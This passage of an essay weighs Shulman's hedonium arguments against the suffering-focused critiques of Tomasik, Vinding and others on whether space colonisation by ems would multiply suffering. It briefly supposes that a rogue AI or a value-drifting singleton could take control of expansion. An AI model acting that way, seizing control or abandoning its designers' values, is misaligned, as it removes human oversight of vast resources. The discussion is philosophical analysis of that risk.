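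Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, then turn to making people happy. Until then they need only carry an instruction to do so, or to obey orders that will arrive later. A seed already has to carry an enormous amount of technical and astronomical data, and the instruction might add a billionth to it. Because most of the seed's mass is machinery, this might slow it by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind, and luck with meteorites would matter far more. By waiting, they avoid the disadvantage of the playful ems in Bostrom's world of drudges, who lose ground because they play every day.

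Shulman argues that the race ends before a handicap of a trillionth can add up, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually decide the race.

Hanson's model also needs settlers' values to vary or mutate, and enough generations for selection to act on them. Shulman replies that computers can compare copies and correct errors, which makes mutation far rarer than in animals. The number of generations matters too. If each colony had a one in 1,000 chance of losing the instruction, about 37 per cent of lines would still have it after 1,000 generations, and 99.8 per cent after two. Two generations might be enough to settle every reachable galaxy. According to the online essay *Relativistic Colonization*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg think one solar system has the materials and energy to send a probe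 to each of these galaxies, and that each probe's copies could then settle every star there. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agrees that long flights leave few generations for evolution, but adds that this plan isn't designed for speed, so competitors might choose a different one.

Hanson and Shulman disagree less about what happens behind the frontier than their early papers suggest. In March 1998 Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders of settled regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said a model was needed to find out. In the 2008 chapter he writes that competition selects only weakly against leaving a few settlers behind for good, and that those few could make a whole region "lively and full". He also expects that capturing an occupied oasis would usually not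 be worth the effort, so they could keep it. But he adds that their aims could be somewhat arbitrary, which means weak selection would let cruel settlers survive as well as kind ones.

A commenter on Shulman's essay, apparently Hanson, accepted that a civilisation could compete first and use its oases later, but said this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

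### What the race uses up

To keep up with the Locusts, the Eudaimonians also have to be wasteful for a while. Going from 99 per cent of the speed of light to 99.9 per cent takes about three and a half times as much energy and adds less than 1 per cent to a craft's speed. But over 10 billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, the faster craft arrives about 90 million years earlier. If the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, the head start could be worth the energy. Shulman answers that the benefit of using energy this way shrinks as the universe fills up, because fewer places are left to win. The Eudaimonians could therefore cut back well before the end, and they would have no reason to burn the last oases they reach.

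The loss could still be large if sending more ships wins more territory. Suppose each civilisation owns half a galaxy, and they divide a second galaxy in proportion to what each spends on the contest. If the Locusts spend everything they have, the Eudaimonians do best by spending about 41 per cent of what they own. They win 29 per cent of the second galaxy and finish with about 0.59 of the original two galaxies. This is less than they would get from the even, waste-free split that Shulman describes as half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly, but it is still substantial.

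Another commenter worried that the probes in this race might suffer too, with each failure feeling something like starving to death. In the earlier example, 999 out of every 1,000 seeds fail. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. He thought that even if their control programs felt about as bad as possible, it wouldn't change his conclusion much. His view assumes that later happiness can make up for the probes' suffering, which a strict negative utilitarian would deny.

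### One per cent of the resources

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) explains why the Eudaimonians might not need a large share of the universe. He defines "hedonium" as computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" as hardware optimised to produce the most pain. He points out that life on Earth uses a tiny part of the Sun's output, and that animals' nervous systems use even less. Efficient computers could run such nervous systems on much less energy, and engineers could then remove whatever didn't contribute to pleasure. A worker has to use much of its computation to do its job, while hedonium, which has no job, can use that computation for pleasure.

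Shulman expects hardware designed for other tasks to matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium. Suppose each unit of resources produces 1 unit of suffering when used by a worker, 1,000 units of pleasure when used for hedonium, and 1,000 units of pain when used for dolorium. The table shows a civilisation with 100 units of resources, at least 99 of which go to workers.

| Use of the last 1 per cent | Happiness | Suffering | Total if both count equally | Total if suffering counts ten times |
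|---|---|---|---|---|
| More workers | 0 | 100 | -100 | -1,000 |
| Hedonium | 1,000 | 99 | +901 | +10 |
| Dolorium | 0 | 1,099 | -1,099 | -10,990 |
| Half hedonium, half dolorium | 500 | 599 | -99 | -5,490 |

If 1 per cent is spent on hedonium, the happiness is about ten times the suffering of all the workers. Spending it on dolorium instead makes the world about eleven times as bad as if it had gone to more workers.

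Shulman concludes that prospects look good for hedonistic utilitarians as long as they can expect moderately more hedonium than dolorium. Suppose the civilisation with 1 per cent hedonium diverts some of its workers' resources to dolorium. If happiness and suffering count equally, the total stays positive until dolorium takes about 0.9 per cent of all resources. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the limit is about 0.001 per cent, or one part dolorium to a thousand parts hedonium.

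If the world contains no dolorium, a good enough design for hedonium can make it better than nothing for anyone with a finite exchange rate between happiness and suffering. If the hedonium produced a million units of happiness instead of a thousand, even someone who wanted 10,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering would prefer that world to nothing. A strict negative utilitarian would still count only the workers' 99 units of suffering.

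Unlike the Eudaimonians' rich lives, hedonium might contain no friendship, art or curiosity, so someone who shares Bostrom's worry about a world without play could find it just as impoverished, however good it felt. Shulman's energy essay addresses people who value pleasure itself.

### Who would make dolorium?

Shulman thinks enough hedonium could come from even weak benevolence, or from people turning themselves or their copies into it for their own enjoyment. A commenter on the essay about settlers suggested that people might instead build private paradises in which other minds suffer, for example as victims in violent games or as animals in simulated wilderness. Shulman expected opposition to cruelty to continue. He also suggested that people could make up for such suffering with a little hedonium, much as they now buy carbon offsets, or avoid it by using actors who enjoy pretending to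 be in pain. Someone who gives priority to reducing suffering could welcome the actors, but the offsets work only if bliss in one mind can make up for pain in another.

Dolorium might also be useful as a threat. A commenter on the energy essay argued that rivals could extort resources from a civilisation that cares about happiness by threatening to create extreme suffering, but would have no reason to threaten one that didn't care. Hedonium and dolorium might therefore tend to appear in the same futures, while ordinary competition might select against spending much on either. One reply asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

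Hedonium could improve the future even if there were also some dolorium. Suppose a civilisation turns 1 per cent of its resources into hedonium, and its enemies turn another 0.05 per cent into dolorium. Compared with a world of workers alone, this one has 1,000 more units of happiness and about 49 more of suffering. Someone who weighs suffering ten times as heavily as happiness would think both worlds worse than nothing, but would still prefer the one with hedonium. Someone who weighs it more than about 20 times as heavily would prefer the world of workers alone.

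### What counts as a unit of pleasure

Shulman expects, by symmetry, that hedonium produces as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain. Knutsson (2017) doubts that anyone has said clearly enough what this means. He imagines someone asking whether it takes more energy to produce a "fearon", a unit of fear, or a "pridon", a unit of pride. Nobody can answer without knowing what counts as one of each, and he thinks units of pleasure and pain pose a similar problem.

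One proposal is to measure feeling in units of the smallest difference someone can notice. But an engineer might then get a high score for suffering by building a mind that has a huge number of barely distinguishable discomforts. Knutsson says such a mind may not strike us as suffering especially severely.

Shulman suggests comparing pleasure and pain using the choices minds make and the number of neurons, or their equivalents, that each feeling involves. Knutsson answers that you need to know which pain equals which pleasure before you can compare the neurons behind them. He also asks how existing choices support H = D. They may count against it, since most people would refuse an hour of torture in return for an hour of their greatest joy. Shulman can reply that nobody has felt anything like hedonium, and he suspects that people who had experienced both extremes would give pain less priority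 than they do now. But this is a prediction about choices nobody has made, so it can't yet be evidence.

Any exchange rate between suffering and happiness also needs units for both, so Shulman isn't the only one who faces this difficulty. A strict negative utilitarian never has to subtract pain from pleasure, but she still has to decide how to add up different pains.

Rough units may be good enough when there is no dolorium. In the table, hedonium could produce a tenth as much happiness as assumed and still just balance the workers' suffering. But when hedonium and dolorium use similar amounts of energy, a twofold error in comparing them could change the sign of the total.

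Knutsson also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. The most efficient hedonium might consist of many faint pleasures, and H could equal D even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. This wouldn't matter to the utilitarians Shulman is addressing, who care about the sum of pleasure and pain. It would matter to someone who thinks pleasure can make up for a headache but not for torture. That person might find a planet of dolorium made entirely of faint discomforts less alarming than one torture chamber.

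Finally, Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to design and build the hardware, and Knutsson notes that dolorium might need fewer. In Shulman's defence, a civilisation could design the hardware once and copy it across a galaxy, so the design effort per copy would be tiny. An easier design would matter more to a small group that wanted dolorium for blackmail.

### Why pain is stronger than pleasure

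Suffering-focused views appeal partly because the worst pains seem much stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman offers an evolutionary explanation. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all the offspring it might have had, while a single mating gives it only a chance at a few more. If an animal can expect four more offspring, and each mating adds a tenth of one on average, the injury matters forty times as much, so evolution favours a much stronger reaction to it. This argument concerns how much an animal can lose in a single event, whereas Ng's concerned how often animals fail. Shulman thinks neither applies to hedonium, because its designers would maximise pleasure instead of using it to guide an animal towards reproduction.

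A commenter called Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating nerves easily produces horrific pain but rarely pleasure. Shulman replied that this asymmetry too comes from evolution. Damage from heat or pressure is easy to detect in one part of the body, so a direct connection to pain is useful, while things that are good for an animal are harder to identify. He saw no need for artificial minds to copy this arrangement.

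In his 2022 *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding accepts that avoiding the worst events probably mattered more to our ancestors than achieving the best ones, but he questions whether pleasure is the opposite of pain. If tranquilists are right that nothing feels better than an absence of craving, hedonium would feel no better than an em calmly absorbed in her typing.

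Vinding cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many kinds of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive state. Shulman's side can answer that Thisdell's bliss came from a human brain, so it can't show what a mind designed for pleasure would feel. Vinding replies that we are ignorant about suffering too, because most of us have never felt anything close to the worst of it. He adds that evolution may have biased us in favour of existing under almost any conditions, which would make us too ready to believe that happiness can make up for suffering.

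Vinding's point about competition challenges Shulman's sums more directly. Intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete, so it may also help future workers compete. If the workers in the table suffered ten times as much as assumed, their 990 units would nearly cancel the hedonium's 1,000. Shulman could reply that workers have to use energy on their jobs, so they should never suffer as efficiently as dolorium. But they could nearly cancel the hedonium without coming close to that efficiency, since ten times the assumed suffering is still only a hundredth of what dolorium produces.

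### Equal strength and equal weight

Vinding's main objection, that not creating a happy mind deprives nobody, would still apply even if engineers could make pleasure as strong as the worst pain. He adds that if pleasure and pain had equal moral weight, torturing some people for the pleasure of others would in principle be right. Shulman's side could avoid this by adding a rule against torturing people, but settling space also raises the question of whether to create new minds, some of whom would suffer.

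On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik tests this with an imaginary button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the bliss as strong as the torture. He accepts that such minds may be possible, but he would not press the button, and he suspects that at least half of people wouldn't either. A defender of Shulman might say that these people can't imagine bliss that strong. Tomasik suggests a milder version, in which one person is terrified during an interrogation and two others enjoy a kiss after a long separation. He thinks many people would still choose to prevent the fear.

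The button may also seem wrong because one mind gets all the pain. The button could instead create a single mind that alternates between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. Tomasik objects that during the torture this mind would give up all its future bliss to make the pain stop. Vinding similarly objects to Shulman's claim that great pleasures and great pains could be "satisfying on balance", because the mind doesn't agree while it is in agony.

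The best reply is that a mind in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to make the bliss last. Tomasik admits that this mirrors his argument and says he sides with the tortured mind because of his moral intuitions. He also accepts that these intuitions very probably come from the evolutionary bias Shulman describes. He says he might have cared more about pleasure if he had grown up in a world where five seconds of it could outweigh a lifetime of pain. He doesn't see this as a reason to change his mind, because he would probably have cared about paperclips in a society that valued them above everything else.

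## Tomasik on whether space colonization would multiply suffering

Shulman's settlers race to the most distant galaxies they can reach and then turn to making people happy. Tomasik expects space settlement to go worse. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which he last revised in 2019, he gives about a 70 per cent chance that if humans or their successors colonize space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. This figure doesn't count happiness, though he accepts that colonization would plausibly create more of that too, and that some people think this would make up for the harm.

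Tomasik writes about "post-humans" in general, but much of his argument applies to ems, who would make good settlers because they need no air or food and can travel as stored files. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he argues that even if AI improves slowly, it will eventually think too fast for people to keep up. People would then have to hand control to "faster human uploads" (ems), to AIs they trust, or to a mixture of the two.

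### Whether human values would be in charge

Tomasik uses Bostrom's 2004 paper to question whether space settlers would share the values of people who look forward to space settlement, as those people often imagine. If competition can replace people who enjoy play and friendship with more efficient workers, the settlers may care about neither. Bostrom thought only a singleton could prevent that.

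Tomasik adds that even a singleton might not act on human values. It might be an AI pursuing a goal that people find pointless, it might fail to keep its values stable while redesigning itself, or its designers might care more about their own gain than about human values. If a singleton is 70 per cent likely to form, and 70 per cent likely to avoid each of these three failures in turn, the chance of a singleton that acts on human values is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent.

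Tomasik thinks a singleton is plausible in the long run. Unlike a king, who can lose power to rebellious servants, a computer could reprogram its servants to want to obey. He also argues that competition is unstable, because one faction may win or all of them may reach a lasting agreement. But even a singleton might have rivals elsewhere. Caspar Oesterheld has suggested that a singleton worried about aliens might hurry to build more powerful successors without being able to check that they shared its goals. Tomasik (2014), in *How Likely Is a Far-Future Utopia?*, also thinks benevolent goals would be hard to maintain over cosmic timescales.

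Tomasik doubts that there is a moral truth for a sufficiently intelligent successor to discover and act on, as some people hope it would. He argues that even if there were one, a superintelligence might ignore it. He points out that many brilliant people eat meat while knowing how much animals suffer for it.

None of this shows that suffering would increase. Bostrom doesn't say how his drudges feel, and an economy with nobody conscious in it might spread across the galaxy without causing any suffering, unless its suffering subroutines count. If people with human values lose control, they can no longer prevent suffering, but that increases suffering only if there is some to prevent. Tomasik expects a great deal of it because settlers would have so much more energy.

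### More starlight, more minds

The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a civilisation that captured 1 per cent of it would have about 20 million times as much light as now reaches the Earth. Tomasik argues that settlers could use this energy to run far more minds than biology supports. Total suffering would increase unless those minds suffered extremely little on average.

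If the settlers ended all suffering on Earth and then used that 1 per cent of sunlight to run minds, they would have to keep suffering per unit of sunlight below a 20-millionth of what it is on Earth today to reduce the total. Engineers might achieve this by designing minds that never suffer, as Pearce hopes, but nearly everyone would have to use such designs. If just one settler in every 10,000 ran minds that suffered as much per unit of sunlight as life on Earth does now, and the rest allowed no suffering at all, total suffering would still be about 2,000 times what it is today.

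Colonization could also reduce suffering. Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that it would outweigh the harm. Nobody has found aliens, and most that exist are probably more like bacteria or plants than animals. Environmentalists might insist on leaving their habitats alone. Scattering capsules of microbes on lifeless planets is also easier than building probes that can find and relieve suffering, so people who want to spread life might have more effect than the rescuers.

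Making other planets habitable in order to spread life would probably take thousands of years. Tomasik expects human-level digital minds within a few hundred, and they wouldn't need habitable planets, so he thinks spreading life this way may never matter much. Simulations worry him more. A civilisation that wanted to know how common different kinds of aliens are might simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets, and most of the simulated animals would die painful deaths soon after birth. AIs preparing for war might simulate huge numbers of battles, much as game-playing programs work through possible moves. If the results depended on how soldiers would behave, a general with access to em files could run copies of the soldiers in the simulations.

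This is a strong case that total suffering would rise if nobody else were going to settle space. Tomasik still puts the chance that human colonization would increase suffering at only 70 per cent. A main reason for his doubt is that humans might settle space before somebody worse does.

### Would aliens do worse?

Tomasik supposes that, counting only suffering, colonization guided by human values would be worth -0.5 and colonization by a typical alien civilization would be worth -1. If humans stay at home, aliens colonize space later with probability P, so the expected value is -P. Human colonization would then cause less expected suffering if P is more than 50 per cent.

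But humans might lose control of their expansion. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that competition or a rogue AI takes over and does as much harm as the aliens would. Human colonization is then worth 0.5 × (-1) + 0.5 × (-0.5) = -0.75, and it is the lesser evil only if P, the chance that aliens would come, is above 75 per cent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. He also thinks the chance of losing control may be higher than 50 per cent. If it is 80 per cent, P would have to be above 90 per cent.

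He then allows the harm from a rogue AI to differ from the harm done by aliens, and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to a rogue AI. The threshold depends on how much harm the rogue AI would do.

| Value of colonization by a rogue AI | Chance of alien colonizers above which humans should go |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent |
| -1 | 75 per cent |
| -3 | 87.5 per cent |

Bostrom's economy with nobody conscious in it would also fit in the first row, as long as its modules feel nothing. Miserable ems would belong in one of the other rows.

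The calculation depends on humans being kinder than a typical alien species, and Tomasik gives some reasons to expect this. Humans seem much more empathetic than most animals on Earth, perhaps because they care for their children and trade with one another, though any species that develops advanced technology may do the same. He also expects us to prefer our own society's morals to a stranger's, since we grew up with them. But human settlers would tend to create minds like their own, which are the most likely to suffer in ways we recognise, and ems are the extreme case because they would have human brains.

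Timing could further weaken the case for going first. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes from a suffering-focused point of view, notes that aliens might need billions of years to reach our stage, by which time the expansion of the universe would have carried many galaxies out of their reach. If they could settle less than three-quarters of the space open to humans, human colonization at -0.75 would be worse than alien colonization even if the aliens were certain to come. But under some models of how civilizations spread, including one of Hanson's, aliens probably would come. The answer therefore depends on several guesses about aliens.

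### More suffering, or more suffering than happiness

Tomasik once asked people how likely it was that human-inspired colonization would "cause net suffering if it happens", by which he meant that it would increase suffering. One classical utilitarian took this to mean more suffering than happiness, and answered 1 per cent. He gave 99 per cent to the claim that suffering would increase. The respondent later withdrew both figures, but the gap between them shows how much the wording matters. Tomasik changed the question's wording to "more suffering than it prevents".

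Tomasik has put the chance that suffering would exceed happiness at slightly under 50 per cent, measuring both as a typical classical utilitarian would. He sees no clear reason why a random collection of minds should contain more of one than the other. People might be altruistic or equal enough for most of them to live well, or a few powerful people might control many powerless ones, as has been very common in history.

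In a separate discussion, Tomasik accepted that expected happiness might be between 2 and 50 times expected suffering, using ordinary people's exchange rates between the two. This sounds far more hopeful than even odds, but the two estimates are compatible if a few unlikely futures contain an enormous amount of happiness. He has suggested this himself, as he finds it plausible that very good futures are more likely than very bad ones.

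| Future | Chance | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly bad | 48 per cent | 8 | 10 |
| Slightly good | 47 per cent | 10 | 8 |
| Wonderful | 5 per cent | 1,000 | 10 |

There is a 48 per cent chance that suffering exceeds happiness. But expected happiness is about 58.5, more than six times the expected suffering of about 9.1.

Tomasik says ordinary people would accept a minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life, an exchange rate he calls "insane". At his own rate, he thinks the future's expected value is almost certainly negative. Someone who accepts his range of 2 to 50 should agree with him only if they weigh suffering at least twice, and perhaps more than 50 times, as heavily as ordinary people do.

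An em economy illustrates how the two questions can have different answers. Suppose 90 per cent of em-years are worth +1 and 10 per cent are worth -3. An average em-year then contains 0.9 units of happiness and 0.3 of suffering, and its value at an exchange rate of r is 0.9 - 0.3r.

| Exchange rate | Value of an average em-year | Value of a trillion em-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +600 billion |
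| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | -2.1 | -2.1 trillion |

In every row of the table, a trillion em-years contain 300 billion units of suffering. If settlers ran a thousand times as many ems, they would create a thousand times as much suffering. Everyone could agree on that and still disagree about whether the expansion was very good or very bad. Someone with an exchange rate of exactly 3 would be indifferent between one em city and a galaxy full of em cities.

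The ratio of happiness to suffering in this example is 3 to 1, near the bottom of Tomasik's range. Hanson would presumably expect a higher ratio. If only 1 per cent of em-years were bad, the ratio would be 33 to 1, and the exchange rate at which the economy became worse than nothing would rise from 3 to 33. The details of em life therefore matter a great deal to people with moderate views, but less to a strict negative utilitarian, who would oppose adding even the better economy to an empty galaxy.

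### Leaving the decision to later generations

One reply to Tomasik is that humanity should survive and let later generations, who will know more about minds and morality, decide whether to continue or stop colonization. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Tomasik objects that this assumes future people would make the right choice. He thinks that if humans discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. The usual impulse is to create life, so people who want less of it are likely to lose the argument.

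Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue that reducing the risk of human extinction is good in expectation, also put little weight on option value. Future people would give up colonization on moral grounds only if they had good values, understood well what colonization would be like, were willing to turn down large profits, and could stop everyone else from going. People like that would probably have colonized space fairly kindly anyway, and the people most likely to do it cruelly wouldn't give it up.

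Suppose three futures are equally likely. Kind settlers would produce +10, careless ones -4 and cruel ones -20, for an average of about -4.7. If the careless settlers realised their mistake and stayed at home, the average would improve to about -3.3. That improvement is worthwhile, but the cruel settlers, who account for most of the expected harm, would still go. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the value of the future is probably between -0.9 and 0.9, and the option to stop adds only 0.07.

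An em civilisation would probably find it especially hard to stop space colonisation, because a single em with a ship could found a population of billions. A decision not to colonise would work only if everyone who disagreed with it still obeyed it. DiGiovanni adds that a civilisation that survives long enough to choose will tend to consist of people who like existing and want to spread, which could bias its reflection however intelligent it became.

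Tomasik sees some value in waiting. He gives perhaps a 10 per cent chance that, after enough reflection, he would conclude that much of the physical universe already contains suffering. If later generations discovered this suffering and could relieve it with little effort, most of them would probably want to, but nobody could do so if humanity had died out. He also imagines a reflective society in which people could briefly experience extreme suffering under controlled conditions, to judge how much it should count. He doesn't think such a society is likely, because the people who take power are usually those best at using it.

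### Do most people's values favour happiness?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for preventing extinction partly because they expect that powerful people in the future will seldom want the reverse of what we value. Some might want what we would want after careful reflection, and others might want things that seem neutral to us. A few might want exactly what we think is bad, but there are vastly more ways to be indifferent to our values than to oppose them. If powerful people spend even a little on other minds' welfare, they are therefore likely to spend more on making those minds happy than on making them miserable. This fits with Shulman's expectation that civilisations would build more hedonium than dolorium.

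They are less confident when they start from present conditions. In one of their models, humans, farmed animals and wild animals all spread into space. The result is positive if they weight each creature by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number. If a human has a million times as many neurons as a fly, the human counts as much as a million flies under the first method but only a thousand under the second, so the second gives much more weight to the short, painful lives of small animals. A future with only ems would avoid this problem because every em would have about the same number of neurons, and the result would depend on how the ems felt.

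Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat beings created as tools separately from the powerful people who own them. They assume that if the owners don't care how the tools feel, the effects on the tools' welfare are random and cancel out on average. A reader objected that farmers' indifference to chickens has led to cramped housing, disease and breeds whose bodies hurt them, which are not random effects. One of the authors agreed that this was speculative and gave the argument about future preferences less weight than later arguments, such as the one that work to prevent extinction also makes smaller catastrophes less likely. Ems with owners are in a somewhat different position, because an owner who could adjust their moods might find that happy ems sell more. But that effect would also be systematic, and it would go the other way in jobs that people do better when anxious.

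DiGiovanni makes a similar point about moral progress. Someone who predicted in 1921 that people would become kinder over the next century might have been right about how people treated one another, but would have missed the growth of factory farming. People may also neglect the suffering of digital minds, which may seem even stranger to us than chickens.

DiGiovanni also questions the numbers Brauner and Grosse-Holz used to compare the suffering that future people might relieve elsewhere with the suffering they might cause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future people would spend 40 times as much on altruistic projects as on malicious ones. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most anyone could justify, partly because some altruists would want to help by creating more life. With his ratio and the rest of their figures, the expected harm exceeds the expected relief. I don't think either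 ratio deserves much confidence, because nobody can measure how future people will spend their money.

DiGiovanni's moral objection doesn't depend on these estimates. If happiness can always make up for suffering, then a world in which everyone is very happy can be worse than one in which many people are in constant agony. Suppose the first world has a billion people, each with a life worth +100, for a total of 100 billion. The second has ten billion tortured people at -100 each and two trillion people with lives barely worth living at +1 each, for a net total of one trillion. If happiness and suffering count equally, the second world is ten times as good.

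A higher exchange rate doesn't solve this. If suffering counts ten times as much, the second world needs slightly more than ten trillion barely good lives to be better, and a civilisation spread across galaxies could provide them. Suffering-focused views avoid the conclusion altogether only if they hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. DiGiovanni finds such views defensible, but he recommends considerable moral uncertainty because they conflict with other principles that are hard to give up.

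He also argues that suffering is easier to produce than value. Many people think a good future needs friendship, knowledge, freedom and much else, so a future missing just one of these could lose most of its value. Pain alone can make a future terrible. People who hold this complex view of value should therefore expect fewer good futures than they might have thought. The argument doesn't apply to Shulman's hedonistic utilitarians, for whom a good future needs only a lot of pleasure.

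### How hard a very good future is to reach

The research organisation Forethought examined the idea of a narrow target in a series of essays published in 2025. *No Easy Eutopia* defines a "mostly-great" future as one that achieves at least half the value of the best future we could feasibly reach. It considers the view that only a narrow range of futures qualify, and that many seemingly wonderful ones fall far short. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, mentions several mistakes that could lose most of the value. For instance, a society might have the wrong attitude to digital beings or misjudge how to trade happiness against suffering. It might also create a small population of excellent lives when a vast population of more modest ones would have been better, or the reverse.

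In the em economy, for example, the average em-year is worth +0.6 at an exchange rate of 1. If hedonium could produce +100 with the same hardware, settlers who filled the galaxy with workers would achieve less than 1 per cent of the good they could have done, though the result would still be much better than an empty galaxy.

Forethought's argument doesn't directly support Tomasik's pessimism, because a future that falls short of the best can still have positive value. But it does affect what people who want a great future should work on. Forethought's *Better Futures* considers a case in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would reach only 10 per cent of its potential if it did. Guaranteeing survival would raise the future's expected value from 8 to 10 per cent of the best possible, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the chance of survival unchanged but bringing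 the future to its full potential would raise the expected value from 8 to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to guarantee either outcome.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns against concluding that the future must therefore be worth almost nothing. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. People might aim for an excellent future in the same way, though the essay gives reasons to expect only limited agreement about what one would look like.

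For ems, this is a reason to worry about what the market would reward. Engineers kept improving aeroplanes because passengers wanted to fly. In a competitive em economy, customers would want contracts checked and pumps designed, and the workers' happiness would improve only when it helped with that. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* recommends more generally that people who care about the long term shift some of their effort from preventing extinction to improving future lives. People can accept this without being suffering-focused, so Tomasik has potential allies.

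### Why Tomasik would rather bargain

Tomasik suggests a deal with people who want to colonize space. Suffering reducers would let colonization go ahead, and in return the colonizers would take more care to prevent suffering. He credits Shulman with encouraging him to think about cooperation, and says he resisted the idea at first. He argues that a deal would avoid the risks of a fight that his side would probably lose, and that it would also help if he has misjudged colonization. He thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that colonization would prevent more suffering than it causes even without a deal, in which case stopping it would do harm.

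The em example shows why both sides might agree. The table compares a safeguard that halves the share of bad em-years, from 10 per cent to 5, with a campaign that halves the chance of colonization. It gives the expected value for each em-year that settlers would otherwise create.

| How someone weighs suffering | No change | Half as many bad em-years | Half the chance of colonization |
|---|---|---|---|
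| Same as happiness | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Ten times as heavily | -2.1 | -0.55 | -1.05 |
| Only suffering counts | -0.3 | -0.15 | -0.15 |

Supporters of colonization would welcome the safeguard but oppose the campaign. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness should also prefer the safeguard, because it replaces bad years with good ones. Even a strict negative utilitarian gains as much from the safeguard as from the campaign, and would find it easier to win support for the safeguard.

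Tomasik suggests that supporters and opponents of space colonization could start cooperating now. If one group raises money for colonization and another raises the same amount against it, they could cancel both campaigns and spend the money on a project they both like. Later, suffering reducers could ask settlers not to spread wildlife or run simulations full of suffering. If supporters of colonization made no concessions, he thinks suffering reducers should be willing to stop cooperating until they did.

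Trying to prevent colonization by neglecting threats to civilization could backfire too, because a disaster that people survived might leave them crueller. In an example about nuclear war, Tomasik assumed a 0.4 per cent chance that it would end technological progress for good, and a chance 40 times as high, or 16 per cent, that it would do great damage from which people would recover. He valued colonization at -0.4 on average, so preventing the first outcome had an expected harm of 0.004 × 0.4 = 0.0016. He then supposed that preventing the second would make the future 5 per cent less barbaric, and that colonization was 20 per cent likely, for an expected benefit of 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0016. Tomasik admitted that he had picked the numbers so that the two would cancel exactly. In March 2013 he added that he had become less convinced by the argument and more worried that work against extinction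 might increase suffering.

All these calculations assume that we can make useful guesses about the distant future. Vinding argues in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* that someone who gave up on predicting consequences could still try to reduce suffering as a matter of good character, though he is sceptical that we are that ignorant. Such a person could object to running an em in distress without knowing whether colonization would increase or reduce suffering overall.

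A bargain does little good if nobody can enforce it after the settlers leave. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would split into different species and cultures, too far apart for any common government, and that each would have reason to fear the others and strike first. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied that this prediction of war was largely unconvincing, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

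Even peaceful settlers could ignore a promise their ancestors had made. An inspector a thousand light-years away would see a colony as it was a thousand years earlier, so safeguards would have to travel with the settlers. Shulman's plan for the Eudaimonians suggests one way to do this, because a probe that can carry an error-checked instruction to make people happy could also carry a rule against running minds in distress. Everyone who launched a probe would have to include the rule, so the two sides would need to reach their bargain before the first launch.
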